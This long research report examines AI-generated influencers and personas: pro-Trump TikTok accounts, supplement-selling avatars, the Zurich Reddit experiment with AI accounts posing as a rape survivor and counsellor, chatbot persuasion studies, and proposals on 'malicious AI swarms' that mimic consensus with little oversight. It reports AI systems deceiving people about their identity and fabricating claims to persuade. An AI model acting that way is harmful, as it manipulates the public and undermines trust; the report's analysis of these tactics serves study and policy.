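TikTok reviewed the 304 accounts and said it had found "zero indication of covert influence operations". It blamed spammers who wanted engagement. Daniel Schiff, who co-directs the Purdue lab, also expects profit to be the main goal. He told AFP that many of these influencers use politics "as a means rather than an end". One pro-Trump persona's profile linked to a shop selling MAGA-themed artwork for up to $500. Political outrage can also be profitable without AI-generated personas. *Paid actors, AI writing* (Tani, 2026) describes a business in which human actors perform AI-written videos attacking Democrats.

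Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit that teaches people about AI's capabilities, thinks the operators of the pro-Trump accounts want to "give an illusion of a consensus". Posting the same opinion from hundreds of seemingly unrelated accounts would serve that purpose, but it would also give a spammer hundreds of chances to go viral.

Both explanations can be true of the same account, since a marketing company may run personas for money while its client wants votes. The co-founder of Doublespeed, a company that sells synthetic influencers, told the Times that it had turned down political clients but that many others accept them. Joan Donovan, who studies media manipulation at Boston University, worries that operators could build an audience for profit and use it for propaganda later.

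Payment records would be the best evidence of an operator's purpose. Schiff would be right about an account if its money came only from subscriptions, sales and platform payouts. If the money came from a campaign, a government or a company working for either, the account would be political whatever the person running it wanted. Platforms can also check whether accounts share devices or log-in locations, so TikTok knows more than outsiders do, but it has an interest in denying that it missed a propaganda campaign. The Times quotes TikTok's conclusion without any payment or log-in data.

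How operators respond when a message fails can give outsiders a clue to their motives. Someone who wants money is likely to switch subjects, or even sides, as Sam did when he tried a liberal persona. Someone who wants to influence an election has a reason to continue with an unpopular message until the vote and then stop. Since the midterms took place in November 2026, researchers can now check which of the surviving accounts stopped posting and which switched subjects.

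The Canadian network is difficult to classify even with this kind of evidence. Steel found no visible way for it to earn money, which suggests it wasn't a business. But the operators used one clip of the creator Andrei Jikh for six scripts. In one he appeared to say that Canada's economy was collapsing, and in another that Canada was building a future beyond the United States. That doesn't look like a campaign for a particular policy. The operators may have wanted to cause division, or they may have been testing which messages attracted viewers before trying to make money.

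### Invented doctors, a monk and an Amish woman

The motive is clearer when a persona sells health products. Melanskia, who appears to be an Amish woman, has more than 300,000 Instagram followers and recommends a drink mix called Modern Antidote, at just under $50 a jar. The account does not disclose that she is AI-generated. The Star's *An Amish avatar and an AI monk are pitching supplements* (2026), another syndicated Times report, identifies the product's owner as Josemaria Silvestrini, a 28-year-old student in Shanghai. More than three dozen independent creators promote the mix for him through what look like personal accounts. Silvestrini claims the mix affects microplastics in the body and says he will run a clinical study when he can afford one. The report also describes an AI-generated Buddhist monk with 125,000 followers who sells fibre supplements. A self-described "hustler" in Miami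 runs that account.

Sellers have also used AI-generated doctors to sell supplements, with reports going back to March 2025, according to Science Feedback. The best-documented case concerns Rosabella, a supplement brand whose promoters earned a commission on each sale through TikTok. 404 Media's *Inside an AI TikTok Shop Slop Factory That Shills Supplements* describes how one of them, Harry Chang, copied a script from another account, changed it and had AI-generated women read it. The video had 1.3 million views, and Chang says it earned him $67,420. He advised other sellers to match the avatar's age to the buyer's.

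Luca Washenko, Rosabella's founder, said the company had paid creators more than $400,000 in a month. Chang was teaching the method on YouTube and Washenko was recruiting promoters, so both had reason to exaggerate. But commissions depend on sales, so if even part of these sums is real, the videos sold a lot of supplements.

In February 2026, Humann sued Ambrosia Brands, the parent company of its competitor Rosabella, over hundreds of videos and advertisements with AI-generated "doctors". Ambrosia replied that Humann had not shown that Ambrosia caused or contributed to other people's posts. Rosabella had earlier told 404 Media that it did not use AI-generated accounts, but one of its job listings called for ten AI videos a day.

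The same month, US health agencies issued recall notices for Rosabella's moringa capsules after linking them to a drug-resistant *Salmonella* outbreak that put several people in hospital. EMARKETER's *AI doctor fakes and phony wellness influencers fuel health scam ads* summarises the case of an older woman with an autoimmune condition who bought Rosabella's moringa after seeing a misleading endorsement on Facebook. She later learned that some of the pills were contaminated, and said her health had worsened while she was taking them. It is unclear from the summary whether the endorser was AI-generated, so the case is better evidence of the harm a false endorsement can cause than of the effect of a synthetic face.

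Some sellers prefer to use a real expert's reputation. In *How academics are being deepfaked on TikTok and Instagram to promote supplements*, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact reports finding deepfakes of doctors and academics promoting health products. One showed Professor Taylor-Robinson giving advice about the menopause, which is not his field.

These cases don't show how common invented doctors are. The Next Web's *AI-generated ‘doctors’ peddling fake cures on TikTok are a ‘huge danger’* reports that the marketing agency Hallam found AI-generated content in 40% of TikTok's most-viewed health videos. That figure includes all AI content, so the share with a fake doctor could be much lower.

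### What the platforms did

Platforms often acted only after a journalist contacted them or published a story. TikTok began removing the 304 accounts after the Times found them, and YouTube said it was removing channels that broke its rules on spam and deception. Meta was less consistent, removing accounts with fake celebrity photographs after an earlier story by Silverman and Mantzarlis but leaving many other undisclosed personas online. They reported ten more, nine of which were still online at publication. Full Fact found that TikTok did not at first remove the deepfakes of academics.

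TikTok automatically labelled only 4% of the videos the Canadian network made from real creators' footage, and all the network's accounts were still active on 11 November 2026. In the simplified version of Wu and colleagues' model, when detection rates are that low, an operator does better by hiding the use of AI, even if disclosing it would reduce a post's value by only 6%. TikTok may be better at recognising other kinds of AI video, though.

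Exposure can hurt a company that the public can identify. A co-founder of the gay dating app Goose left after a scandal over its use of AI-generated influencers, as Landymore reported in *Dating App Cofounder Bails After Scandal Over Using Fake AI-Generated Influencers* (2026). Foster's operator, who is still anonymous, lost an Instagram account.

### Did people believe the personas were real?

Some users clearly mistook the personas for real people, but nobody knows what proportion did. The researchers the Times consulted thought the comments suggested that many users believed the pro-Trump avatars were real. Foster's posts drew more than 100,000 comments. One person asked, "Why do you NEVER reply?", while others pointed out that Foster was AI. Most compliments and heart emojis don't show whether users were fooled, because people leave the same ones for Miquela and other openly artificial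 characters.

Some people also knew the personas were fake and didn't mind. Sam says that when he told paying subscribers Emily was artificial, two or three replied that they had guessed but would support her because she supported Trump. Others asked whether she was real and then carried on talking about their day. Watson (2026), in *An AI-generated influencer entered Alabama 'RushTok'*, reports that some fans of Janie, Olivia Moore's $100 TikTok persona, didn't care that she was fake either.

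People also overestimate their ability to recognise AI-generated faces, according to a February 2026 study in the *British Journal of Psychology* cited by The Star. Asking a chatbot may not help, because Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, a policy institute, found that most of the chatbots they tested could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when the same chatbot had made them.

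After fake AI videos and messages spread around a lower house election in Japan, a survey by Shinichi Yamaguchi of the International University of Japan found that 51.5% of respondents believed such fake news, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated influencers flood social media with pro-Trump content ahead of midterms*. The article doesn't specify how many people took part, or whether the 51.5% includes respondents who hadn't seen the fake items. The figure also measures belief in fake political content, not in personas. Someone can believe a false story while knowing that its presenter is artificial, or trust the presenter and doubt the story.

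### Attention is not persuasion

Bots can inflate followers, views and comments. Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that Russian operators used bots to raise the view counts of invented posts about celebrities and Democratic candidates before the midterms. A high count can make a real viewer think a post matters. Sam got a similar result without bots by making people replay his videos.

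A large following like Foster's is hard to interpret. Some of the photos had more than 30,000 likes, and the account averaged roughly 2,000 comments per post. For an account with a million followers, that is about 3.2 likes and comments per 100 followers. In the study of 99,680 influencer posts, accounts with at least a million followers averaged 6.7. Fake followers would produce a low rate like Foster's, but so would real people who followed out of curiosity and then lost interest.

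By contrast, the Canadian network had many views but few followers. Most of its TikTok followers were in Canada (16,055) and the United States (14,467), so it had fewer than about 61,000 in total, or under 240 per account. Yet its TikTok videos had about 18 million plays, so TikTok must have shown them mostly to people who did not follow the accounts. Those viewers had little chance to form a parasocial relationship with the speaker, unless they already knew the real influencer whose face the operators had stolen.

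Payments are better evidence of influence than any of these counts, because a subscriber or buyer has spent money. Modern Antidote's customers left reviews on Amazon, some saying they felt better and one calling it an "AI SCAM". But a sale doesn't show how much the persona contributed, since some buyers might have bought a similar supplement from a human influencer or a plain advertisement.

Political persuasion doesn't even have a measure equivalent to sales. The people most likely to follow a pro-Trump soldier probably supported Trump already, so their agreement in the comments doesn't show that Foster changed their views. To find out, researchers would have to compare the opinions of people who saw the posts with those of similar people who did not.

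## Can a synthetic persona change beliefs as well as purchases?

No study described here directly tests whether a persona like Jessica Foster changes political opinions, but several test part of the question. Experiments with virtual influencers show people a single post about a cause. A five-month field experiment measured changes in political views, but the content creators in it were human. Studies of chatbots measure opinions before and after a conversation with an AI that has no invented life and no followers.

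### Virtual influencers with a cause

Public bodies and charities already use virtual influencers to promote causes. In April 2020 the World Health Organization worked with Knox Frost, a computer-generated 20-year-old with about a million Instagram followers, to spread advice on Covid-19 and raise money for its response fund. The conservation charity WWF had Noonoouri promote Earth Hour. Without a comparison group, researchers can't tell from likes whether such a campaign led anyone to wash their hands more often or change their mind about the climate.

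*Virtual influencers and pro-environmental causes* (Gerrath, Olya and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on climate messages. In the first, 436 people in Britain saw a mock Instagram post in which a virtual influencer called Fran supported a government climate campaign. The caption was either warm, saying that Fran was worried about a UN report and cared deeply about the planet, or factual, giving the level of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere and a target for cutting emissions. Interest in hearing more about the campaign averaged 4.21 on a seven-point scale with the warm caption and 3.77 with the factual one (*d* of about 0.26). Whether Fran had Noonoouri's face or a more humanlike one made no significant difference.

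The second experiment, with 415 people, added a human influencer. People felt closer to the human than to the virtual influencer (4.73 against 3.74 out of 7, a *d* of about 0.69), but their interest in the campaign did not differ significantly. Saumer and colleagues found a similar pattern with insomnia advice from the invented Ava. But with about 200 people per group, Gerrath and colleagues could easily have missed a difference in interest smaller than a *d* of 0.28.

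Neither experiment shows that a virtual influencer changed anyone's mind. The researchers didn't ask for people's views beforehand, and everyone saw some kind of post, so the results only compare one caption or face with another. People can also want to hear more about a campaign without believing its claims.

Gerrath and colleagues also interviewed 16 social media users, who were suspicious of human influencers on this subject. Several complained that influencers don't live by their own advice, and one described influencers who talk about protecting the Earth but post pictures from private jets. A virtual influencer has no private life to contradict its message. The interviewees knew that people controlled these characters, but thought this made the posts more credible, because someone who stays hidden can speak honestly. Emily Hart's creator, however, used his anonymity to express views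 he didn't hold.

Other audiences have been warier. Participants in research by Chen, an advertising scholar at the University of Florida, saw some value in using virtual influencers for awareness campaigns, but they also saw problems with authenticity, emotional resonance and accountability.

### Five months with human creators

The best evidence that following someone online can change political views comes from human creators. For *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 before the 2024 presidential election and encouraged most of them to start following five creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube between August and December.

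The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three kinds of creator:

- **Mostly political creators** covered news from a progressive and often partisan angle. About 77% of their videos were political.
- **Mostly apolitical creators** usually made videos about subjects such as food, fashion or celebrities. About 20% of their videos were political, including some that a fellowship programme had paid them to make on climate change, democracy, the economy and health.
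- **Non-political creators** served as a placebo, to separate the effect of political content from the effect of spending more time on social media.

A control group received no encouragement to follow anyone, and another group received progressive messages by text and email. Recommending creators had only a modest effect on what people watched, so the researchers also offered some participants $20 for passing each of nine quizzes about their creators' videos. The main results are for these participants, who watched an average of 11 to 15 videos per creator.

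Political knowledge rose in all three creator groups. After following either kind of progressive creator, people held policy views about 0.1 standard deviations more liberal than those of the placebo group, partly because the placebo group had moved to the right. Chmel and colleagues suggest that this shift happened because the placebo group was spending more time on social media while conservative content was doing well there.

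When participants gave money in January 2025, those who had followed progressive creators also favoured liberal over conservative causes by about 10 percentage points more than either the control or the placebo group. Those who had followed the mostly political creators were also several points more likely to report voting for Kamala Harris. But the researchers found no effect on whether people voted, registered or attended protests.

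These estimates are less precise than you might expect from a study of 4,716 people. The researchers split participants among many conditions, leaving about 360 people in each group that took the quizzes, and about a quarter of all participants had dropped out by January. A simple comparison of two groups of 360 would usually miss a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. The researchers improved their chances of detecting one by adjusting for each person's earlier answers, but the true effects could still be noticeably larger or smaller than the estimates.

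Two of the researchers work at Incite Studio and helped design the study, which was a collaboration with managers of the fellowship programme. They had no access to the data, and the team registered its hypotheses in advance.

### Why rarely discussing politics may help

The mostly apolitical creators changed policy views about as much as the mostly political ones did, with far fewer political videos. Suppose someone watched 65 typical videos, 13 from each of five creators. About 13 of the 65 would be political if the creators were mostly apolitical, and about 50 if they were mostly political. The effect per political video would then be almost four times as large for the mostly apolitical creators.

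Participants also rated the apolitical creators as more informative and trustworthy. People who felt more connected to their creators seemed to change their views more. Chmel and colleagues conclude that creators can gain political influence either by posting about politics often or by building trust and posting about politics occasionally.

That explanation is plausible but not proven. The two groups of creators differed in more than how often they discussed politics. For example, the apolitical creators were more often women, and their fellowship videos were fact-checked and non-partisan. Five extra political videos may also have less effect after 50 than after none, whoever makes them. To isolate the effect of rarity, researchers would need the same creators to post about politics at different rates.

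An operator could still use the finding by having a persona post recipes for a year and then mention a tax proposal, which might be more persuasive than the same message from a persona in a MAGA cap. Joan Donovan described this danger, in which an audience built for profit is later used for propaganda. But followers may leave when the subject changes. Chmel and colleagues cite a study by Kim and York in which loyal commenters on Instagram influencers' posts disengaged when the influencers suddenly became political after the Israel–Hamas conflict broke out. They also cite a month-long field experiment with college students that found no change in attitudes.

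Whether synthetic personas could match these human creators depends partly on why audiences trust the creators. If the trust comes from seeing a familiar face every few days, a persona can probably earn it too, since the young women in the Dutch experiment became attached to an influencer labelled as virtual. But political creators often argue from experience, such as a medical bill or a rent increase. An openly artificial persona has no such experiences, and people may reject its story for the same reason they rejected Rico's opinion of restaurant food. An operator can avoid this problem by hiding that the persona is artificial, as long as nobody finds out.

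### What AI can do in conversation

A language model can change opinions without a face or followers. In December 2025, Lin, Rand and colleagues published a study in *Nature* in which 2,306 Americans chatted with an AI that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that three rounds of messages moved people's candidate preference by about 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third of the effect remained a month later.

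Someone who moves from 20 to 23 on that scale still strongly prefers the same candidate, so a shift of 2 or 3 points doesn't mean that 2% or 3% of voters switched sides. Even so, David Rand said in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* that the effect was substantially bigger than he would expect from traditional campaign advertisements.

The effect was strongest among people who initially opposed the AI's candidate. It was much larger, at more than 10 points, when about 500 people in Massachusetts discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Most Americans had years to form an opinion of Trump, while few had probably thought much about psychedelics policy. An AI-run persona would presumably have more influence over an obscure local vote than over a presidential election.

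Participants in Lin and colleagues' study knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Identity disclosure therefore doesn't prevent persuasion once a conversation has started. This is compatible with the drop of more than 20% in link clicks that Wang, Jung and Bapna found. Their consumers could ignore a labelled influencer, while Lin and colleagues' participants had agreed to talk to an AI. A label may do more to stop people from starting a conversation than to protect those who continue.

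The much larger companion study in *Science*, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss 707 political issues with 19 language models. A version designed to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by an estimated 16 points on average, and by 26 points among people who had disagreed with its position, according to Vargiu and Nai. The models that gave the most information were the most persuasive, but they also made the most errors. Rand told Scientific American that a model starts making up claims when it runs out of accurate evidence. The anonymous operator of a fake soldier has no reputational reason to avoid this, unlike a company that cares about its name.

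### Is AI more persuasive than people?

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons of language models with humans, from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The two were about equally persuasive on average, with a difference of 0.02 standard deviations in favour of the models (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09).

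But the average combines very different tests. In seven of the 12 comparisons, people read a single message and couldn't reply. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7, and the researchers stopped searching for studies in May 2025. When they analysed model, topic and format together, AI did comparatively better in conversations than in single messages. They warn that 12 results are too few for such a detailed analysis.

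A broader meta-analysis by Huang and Wang covered 121 experiments with 53,977 participants. As *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises it, AI and human communicators had similar effects on attitudes and behaviour, but AI had less effect on people's stated intentions. In one-way communication, such as a newscast, AI affected behaviour more than humans did.

More recent evidence favours AI over human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in Britain discussed policy proposals by text with either an AI or a human. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared the changes with those in a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political.

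| Human persuaders | Effect on agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. The last row covers 43 of them who returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them. Among people who initially opposed the position they were assigned to hear, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

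The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

A caption or a 20-second video has no room for 300 words of evidence, so an AI-run persona would probably lose much of its advantage in public posts and regain it in private messages. But even the restricted AI was about as persuasive as a coached elite debater, whom an operator in Sam's position could never have hired to answer Emily Hart's messages.

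In a separate experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm at raising real donations for Save the Children.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), however, found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. It used older models and different instructions than Hackenburg and colleagues did, so its results are weaker evidence about current systems than theirs.

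### Would a persona make the AI more persuasive?

The chatbot studies suggest that facts work best, but in Gerrath and colleagues' experiment the warm caption beat the factual one. These results probably conflict less than they appear to. The factual caption gave a carbon dioxide reading to a tenth of a part per million without explaining why it mattered, whereas a chatbot can choose a fact that answers the objection someone has just raised. A warm persona might attract attention with its posts and then persuade people with facts in private messages, but these studies did not test that combination.

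An invented identity could also make an AI less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT spent three rounds trying to correct people's misconceptions about economics, and was less persuasive when they perceived it as politically biased. A persona with a MAGA cap or an anti-Trump slogan shows its bias in every picture, which may please supporters but makes it harder to persuade anyone else. A persona known for cooking or fitness wouldn't have that problem, at least at first.

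It is also unclear whether months of exposure would change opinions much more than a single good conversation. If answers on a 0-to-100 scale have a standard deviation of 30 points, the effect of 0.1 standard deviations that Chmel and colleagues found equals 3 points, about the same as the immediate effect of one chat about Harris or Trump. After a month, though, only about 1 point of the chat's effect remained. Followers hear from a persona again before they forget its last message, so its main advantage may be in maintaining a change of opinion.

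### The Reddit test

The University of Zurich carried out the closest test of AI-run personas on people who didn't know they were in an experiment. For about four months ending in March 2025, its researchers used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts posed as people including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, another AI model first guessed the recipient's age, gender and politics from their earlier posts.

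On this forum, users award a "delta" to a commenter who changes their mind. The researchers' draft reported that the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human comments. After the forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, the researchers agreed not to publish the results.

Users and ethicists condemned the experiment because nobody had consented to it. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, and the moderators said they would have refused permission. The false identities made the deception worse, since people had discussed sexual violence and race in response to made-up firsthand accounts. Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment morally and legally wrong.

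The draft's figures would be striking if they were right, but they don't show how much the identities contributed. The AI comments differed from the human ones in length, effort and style as well as claimed identity. Users of r/changemyview have also asked strangers to change their minds, unlike most people scrolling through Instagram. They award deltas immediately after an argument, so a delta doesn't show what they believe a month later. The accounts also gave people no lasting character to follow, so the test provides little evidence about parasocial relationships.

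### What the 2026 midterms can tell us

Three weeks after the midterm elections, NPR published *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026). James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won the Senate race in Texas. Republican strategists told NPR that campaigns were still learning how to use AI in ads.

A candidate can win despite an advertisement that lost them votes. Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point. If an AI-generated advertisement worked as well as any other, its effect would therefore be impossible to detect in the results of most races, which also depend on the economy, the candidates and the other side's advertisements.

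Advertisements and deepfakes of candidates are also poor tests of personas. Viewers know that a campaign advertisement comes from someone who wants their vote, so they can use their persuasion knowledge against it. A persona's followers may think they are hearing from an ordinary nurse or soldier. They have also chosen to see the persona, while an advertisement interrupts whatever people wanted to watch. A deepfake of a candidate is meant to make voters believe something new about a politician they may already know well, whereas a persona gives them a new person to trust.

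The midterms therefore give some reason to doubt that AI-generated video is irresistible, but very little evidence about undisclosed personas like those on the 304 TikTok accounts.

### The experiment that is missing

None of the studies described here had people follow an AI-run persona for months and then measured their beliefs. Each lacked at least one essential part:

| Study | Invented identity | Months of exposure | AI-written messages | Measure of changed opinion |
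|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gerrath and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
| Chmel and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lin, Rand and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| University of Zurich | Yes | No | Yes | Users' own reports |

Researchers could fill the gap by adapting Chmel and colleagues' design. They would randomly assign people to follow human creators, AI-run personas with a clear label, or the same personas without a label, and survey everyone before, during and after. If the personas sometimes answered private messages, researchers could also test whether conversation added to the effect of the posts.

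An experiment comparing how much human creators and synthetic personas change beliefs would have to be large. If human creators shifted views by 0.1 standard deviations and personas by half as much, researchers would need about 6,300 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If people's earlier answers explained 70% of the variation in their later ones, adjusting for them would reduce that to about 1,900 per group, still more than five times the size of Chmel and colleagues' quiz groups.

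The group without labels would also raise the problem that ended the Zurich project. Researchers could ask participants to agree in advance to follow accounts that might be artificial, and tell them at the end which ones were. That would be more honest, but the warning might make participants more suspicious than ordinary followers, so the experiment could underestimate how persuasive a hidden persona can be.

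## What do automation and large numbers of personas add?

Most of the famous virtual influencers are single characters run by a team of people. With current tools, a single operator can run hundreds of AI-controlled personas, each with its own face, name and account. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) give the fullest warning about this in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy article in *Science*. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

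None of the networks that journalists exposed before the midterms clearly fits that definition. For instance, several clusters among the 304 pro-Trump TikTok accounts used identical language, whereas the agents in a swarm would vary it. Schroeder and colleagues expect harms mainly where platforms reward coordinated messages and put engagement before authenticity.

Renée DiResta (2026), who studies influence operations at Georgetown University, is more cautious. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, an article for the legal and security site Lawfare, she accepts that generative AI can increase both the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question.

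The case for alarm depends on four advantages that automation might bring: cheaper posts, private replies to each follower, rapid testing, and the appearance that many people agree.

### Cheaper posts

Zuhair Lakhani, a co-founder of Doublespeed, which sells synthetic influencers in bulk, estimated that each of the pro-Trump avatar posts probably cost $1 to $3 to generate, according to The Star. According to a16z's *Doublespeed* page, which markets the company to investors and customers, one person can now do the work of a 30-person team that cost $40,000, at a tenth of the price. The page doesn't identify a client or campaign, or specify how much work the $40,000 used to buy.

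The company's prices are more informative. Ynetnews' *Public opinion for sale* reports monthly plans from $1,500 to $7,500, the most expensive of which includes up to 3,000 posts. A client who used all 3,000 would pay $2.50 per post. This is consistent with Lakhani's estimate, but both figures come from the same company.

AI generates Doublespeed's accounts and posts, and a person does the last 5% as "touch up" work, according to 404 Media's *a16z-Backed Startup Sells Thousands of ‘Synthetic Influencers’ to Manipulate Social Media*. Doublespeed publishes the posts from a phone farm, a collection of real smartphones that makes the activity look like it comes from ordinary users. A hacker who broke into the system could control more than 1,000 phones. 404 Media found that the accounts were promoting products, often without the required sponsorship disclosure.

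A post that costs less may also sell less. A $500 post by a human that sells 100 jars of a supplement is a better buy than a $2 post by an avatar that sells none. Kseniia Petrina, who runs an influencer marketing company, said in Digiday's *The state of generative AI in the creator economy* that brands were testing AI influencers but that she had seen no real proof that they outperformed human creators.

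Low costs make some campaigns profitable that would otherwise lose money. A human creator wouldn't make a post for $3, but an operator who spends $2 on a post and earns $3 in commission makes a profit, and can do this thousands of times.

### Private replies to each follower

A language model can reply to each of a million followers, which a human influencer can't do. AI has been most persuasive in private conversation in experiments, including one in which it beat elite debaters.

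Operators could also tailor the replies to each person. In *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, Gary Marcus, one of Schroeder's co-authors, points to a cache of documents about GoLaxy. A Vanderbilt University institute described GoLaxy as an AI-driven influence machine that combines harvested data, profiles of individuals and AI personas. The documents are evidence that somebody wants to tailor messages this way, but not that it works.

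Operators may gain little from profiling their followers' ages or fears. In *Weaponising AI*, Olejnik (2026) argues that language models can shift political attitudes by producing large amounts of plausible, authoritative-sounding information, without psychological profiling or highly personalised messages. The debating experiment is consistent with this, since the AI lost its lead over coached debaters when it had to write at human length and speed. Even without profiling, private messages would still help, because they leave room for a long argument.

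The bigger obstacle is getting people to talk. Participants in the experiments had agreed to a conversation about politics, whereas a persona's followers have to start one or answer a message from a stranger. Some clearly want to talk, like the person who asked Jessica Foster why she never replied. But Emily Hart's subscribers often wrote about their marriages and loneliness, and nobody has measured how many would have kept talking if the conversation had turned to a policy issue such as taxes.

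### Testing faces and messages

In an A/B test, marketers show two versions of an advertisement to similar audiences and keep the one that does better. Schroeder and colleagues expect that swarms could run millions of small tests like this and spread the winning versions faster than any human team. Doublespeed already sells a simple form of this testing under the slogan "one video, 100 ways", according to Ynetnews. Its system makes dozens of versions of a video, tracks which ones do well and copies those with slight changes.

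Tests with small audiences can mislead. Suppose an operator makes 100 equally good versions of a video, each gets 2,000 views, and each viewer has a 3% chance of liking it. The average version would get 60 likes, but the best of the 100 would get about 79 by luck alone, so copying it would give the operator no advantage. Operators can reduce this problem by retesting the apparent winners, which costs a few dollars. The platform also chooses who sees each version, so one face may seem to work better only because the platform showed it to keener viewers.

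They also need to measure the outcome they want. Someone selling supplements can test directly for sales by checking which video earned the most commission, but someone trying to win votes sees only views, likes and comments. Choosing versions by those measures will favor the ones that attract attention, perhaps mostly from people who already agree. Sam changed Emily Hart's opinions in response to feedback from her audience, but there is no evidence that this changed her followers' opinions.

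Rapid testing should therefore help sellers more than political operators, unless the political operators also survey the people who see their posts.

### The appearance of agreement

People often decide what is normal or true by looking at what others think. Independent reports from 300 people that a bridge is shaking are strong evidence, but if one person wrote them all, they are only one person's word, and readers can't tell. Schroeder and colleagues call the false agreement that AI personas could create in this way "synthetic consensus". They argue that it would also damage the wisdom of crowds, in which many people's combined judgements tend to beat an expert's, because this depends on people judging independently.

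*Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found in an experiment that people's opinions moved further when a majority of AI agents agreed. The effect was clearer in the size of the opinion changes than in their direction, and it was almost absent for normative tasks. This suggests that a crowd of personas might change people's views on facts more than their views on values.

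The best measurement on a real platform is of what people talk about. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) is an interview with Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who tracked 11 stories that a Russian campaign invented about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. One was that his wife had bought a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery. The campaign put each story online and used influencers to spread it until ordinary users repeated it.

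Warren and Linvill could estimate the reach of the Cartier story by counting posts on X that contained both "Zelenskyy" and "Cartier", because hardly anyone had mentioned the two together before. On average, each of the 11 stories accounted for about 8% of all posts about Zelenskyy in the week after it appeared.

That is a large share for an invented story, but it doesn't measure how many people believed it. A post mocking the Cartier story would contain the same two words as a post repeating it. Warren and Linvill also chose well-documented stories, so they may have missed some that failed. And the campaign relied on influencers, not a swarm. Linvill argues that changing the conversation can be as powerful as changing minds, because policymakers may mistake what people are posting about for what the public believes. If so, a false consensus could affect policy without persuading voters,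 but the 8% figure doesn't test that either.

In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, ran fake accounts on Twitter. Schroeder and colleagues cite research finding that 1% of users saw 70% of the agency's content and that it had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They suggest that AI could overcome the limits on cost, speed and experimentation that held back a human workforce. But removing those limits would not necessarily widen the audience. If the same 1% of users see most of the posts, extra posts may reach the same people again.

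False consensus would be easier to create in a small group. Twenty personas would go unnoticed on TikTok but could dominate a town's discussion forum, where the other members might assume that their neighbours had changed their minds.

### Does the face or the script matter more?

Some operators use AI to write scripts and hire people to read them. Tani calls these accounts "ghost creators". He traced a network of political YouTube channels to Caleb Chan, a recent graduate whose company, Virelox, advertised for people to read news commentary at $26 a video. Viewers saw "William", "Omar" or "Victoria Foster" attack Democratic politicians on what looked like a personal channel. These are synthetic personas because the characters are invented, even though real actors play them.

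The scripts appeared to be written wholly or partly by language models. TNW's *A political video network hired real actors to read its AI scripts* reports that the research company Riddance AI analysed 622 transcripts and found 304 passages that two of the channels shared. The network had more than 45 million views and 90,000 comments. Many of the commenters were also active on other right-leaning channels, so most were probably real people.

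Operators with entirely synthetic presenters have had larger audiences:

- DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes a network with AI-written scripts and artificial news anchors covering Russia's war in Ukraine.
- Indicator found 24 channels with more than 1.7 billion views that mainly or only posted AI-generated videos about courts, the law and policing.
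- Graphika found recurring AI personas whose viewers left comments and questions, even though most of the YouTube videos had a label saying that they involved AI.

Hiring famous people doesn't guarantee a large audience either. Tenet Media hired commentators who had more than seven million followers between them. According to Columbia Journalism Review, Tenet's nearly 2,000 videos received more than 16 million views on YouTube, or roughly 8,000 each.

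These comparisons are rough because the networks covered different subjects over different periods. Still, an operator evidently doesn't need a synthetic face or a famous one to get millions of views. The ghost creators and the synthetic presenters both use cheap, sensational scripts, so the script probably matters more for reach than the face. Researchers could test this by having an actor and an avatar read the same script to randomly chosen viewers.

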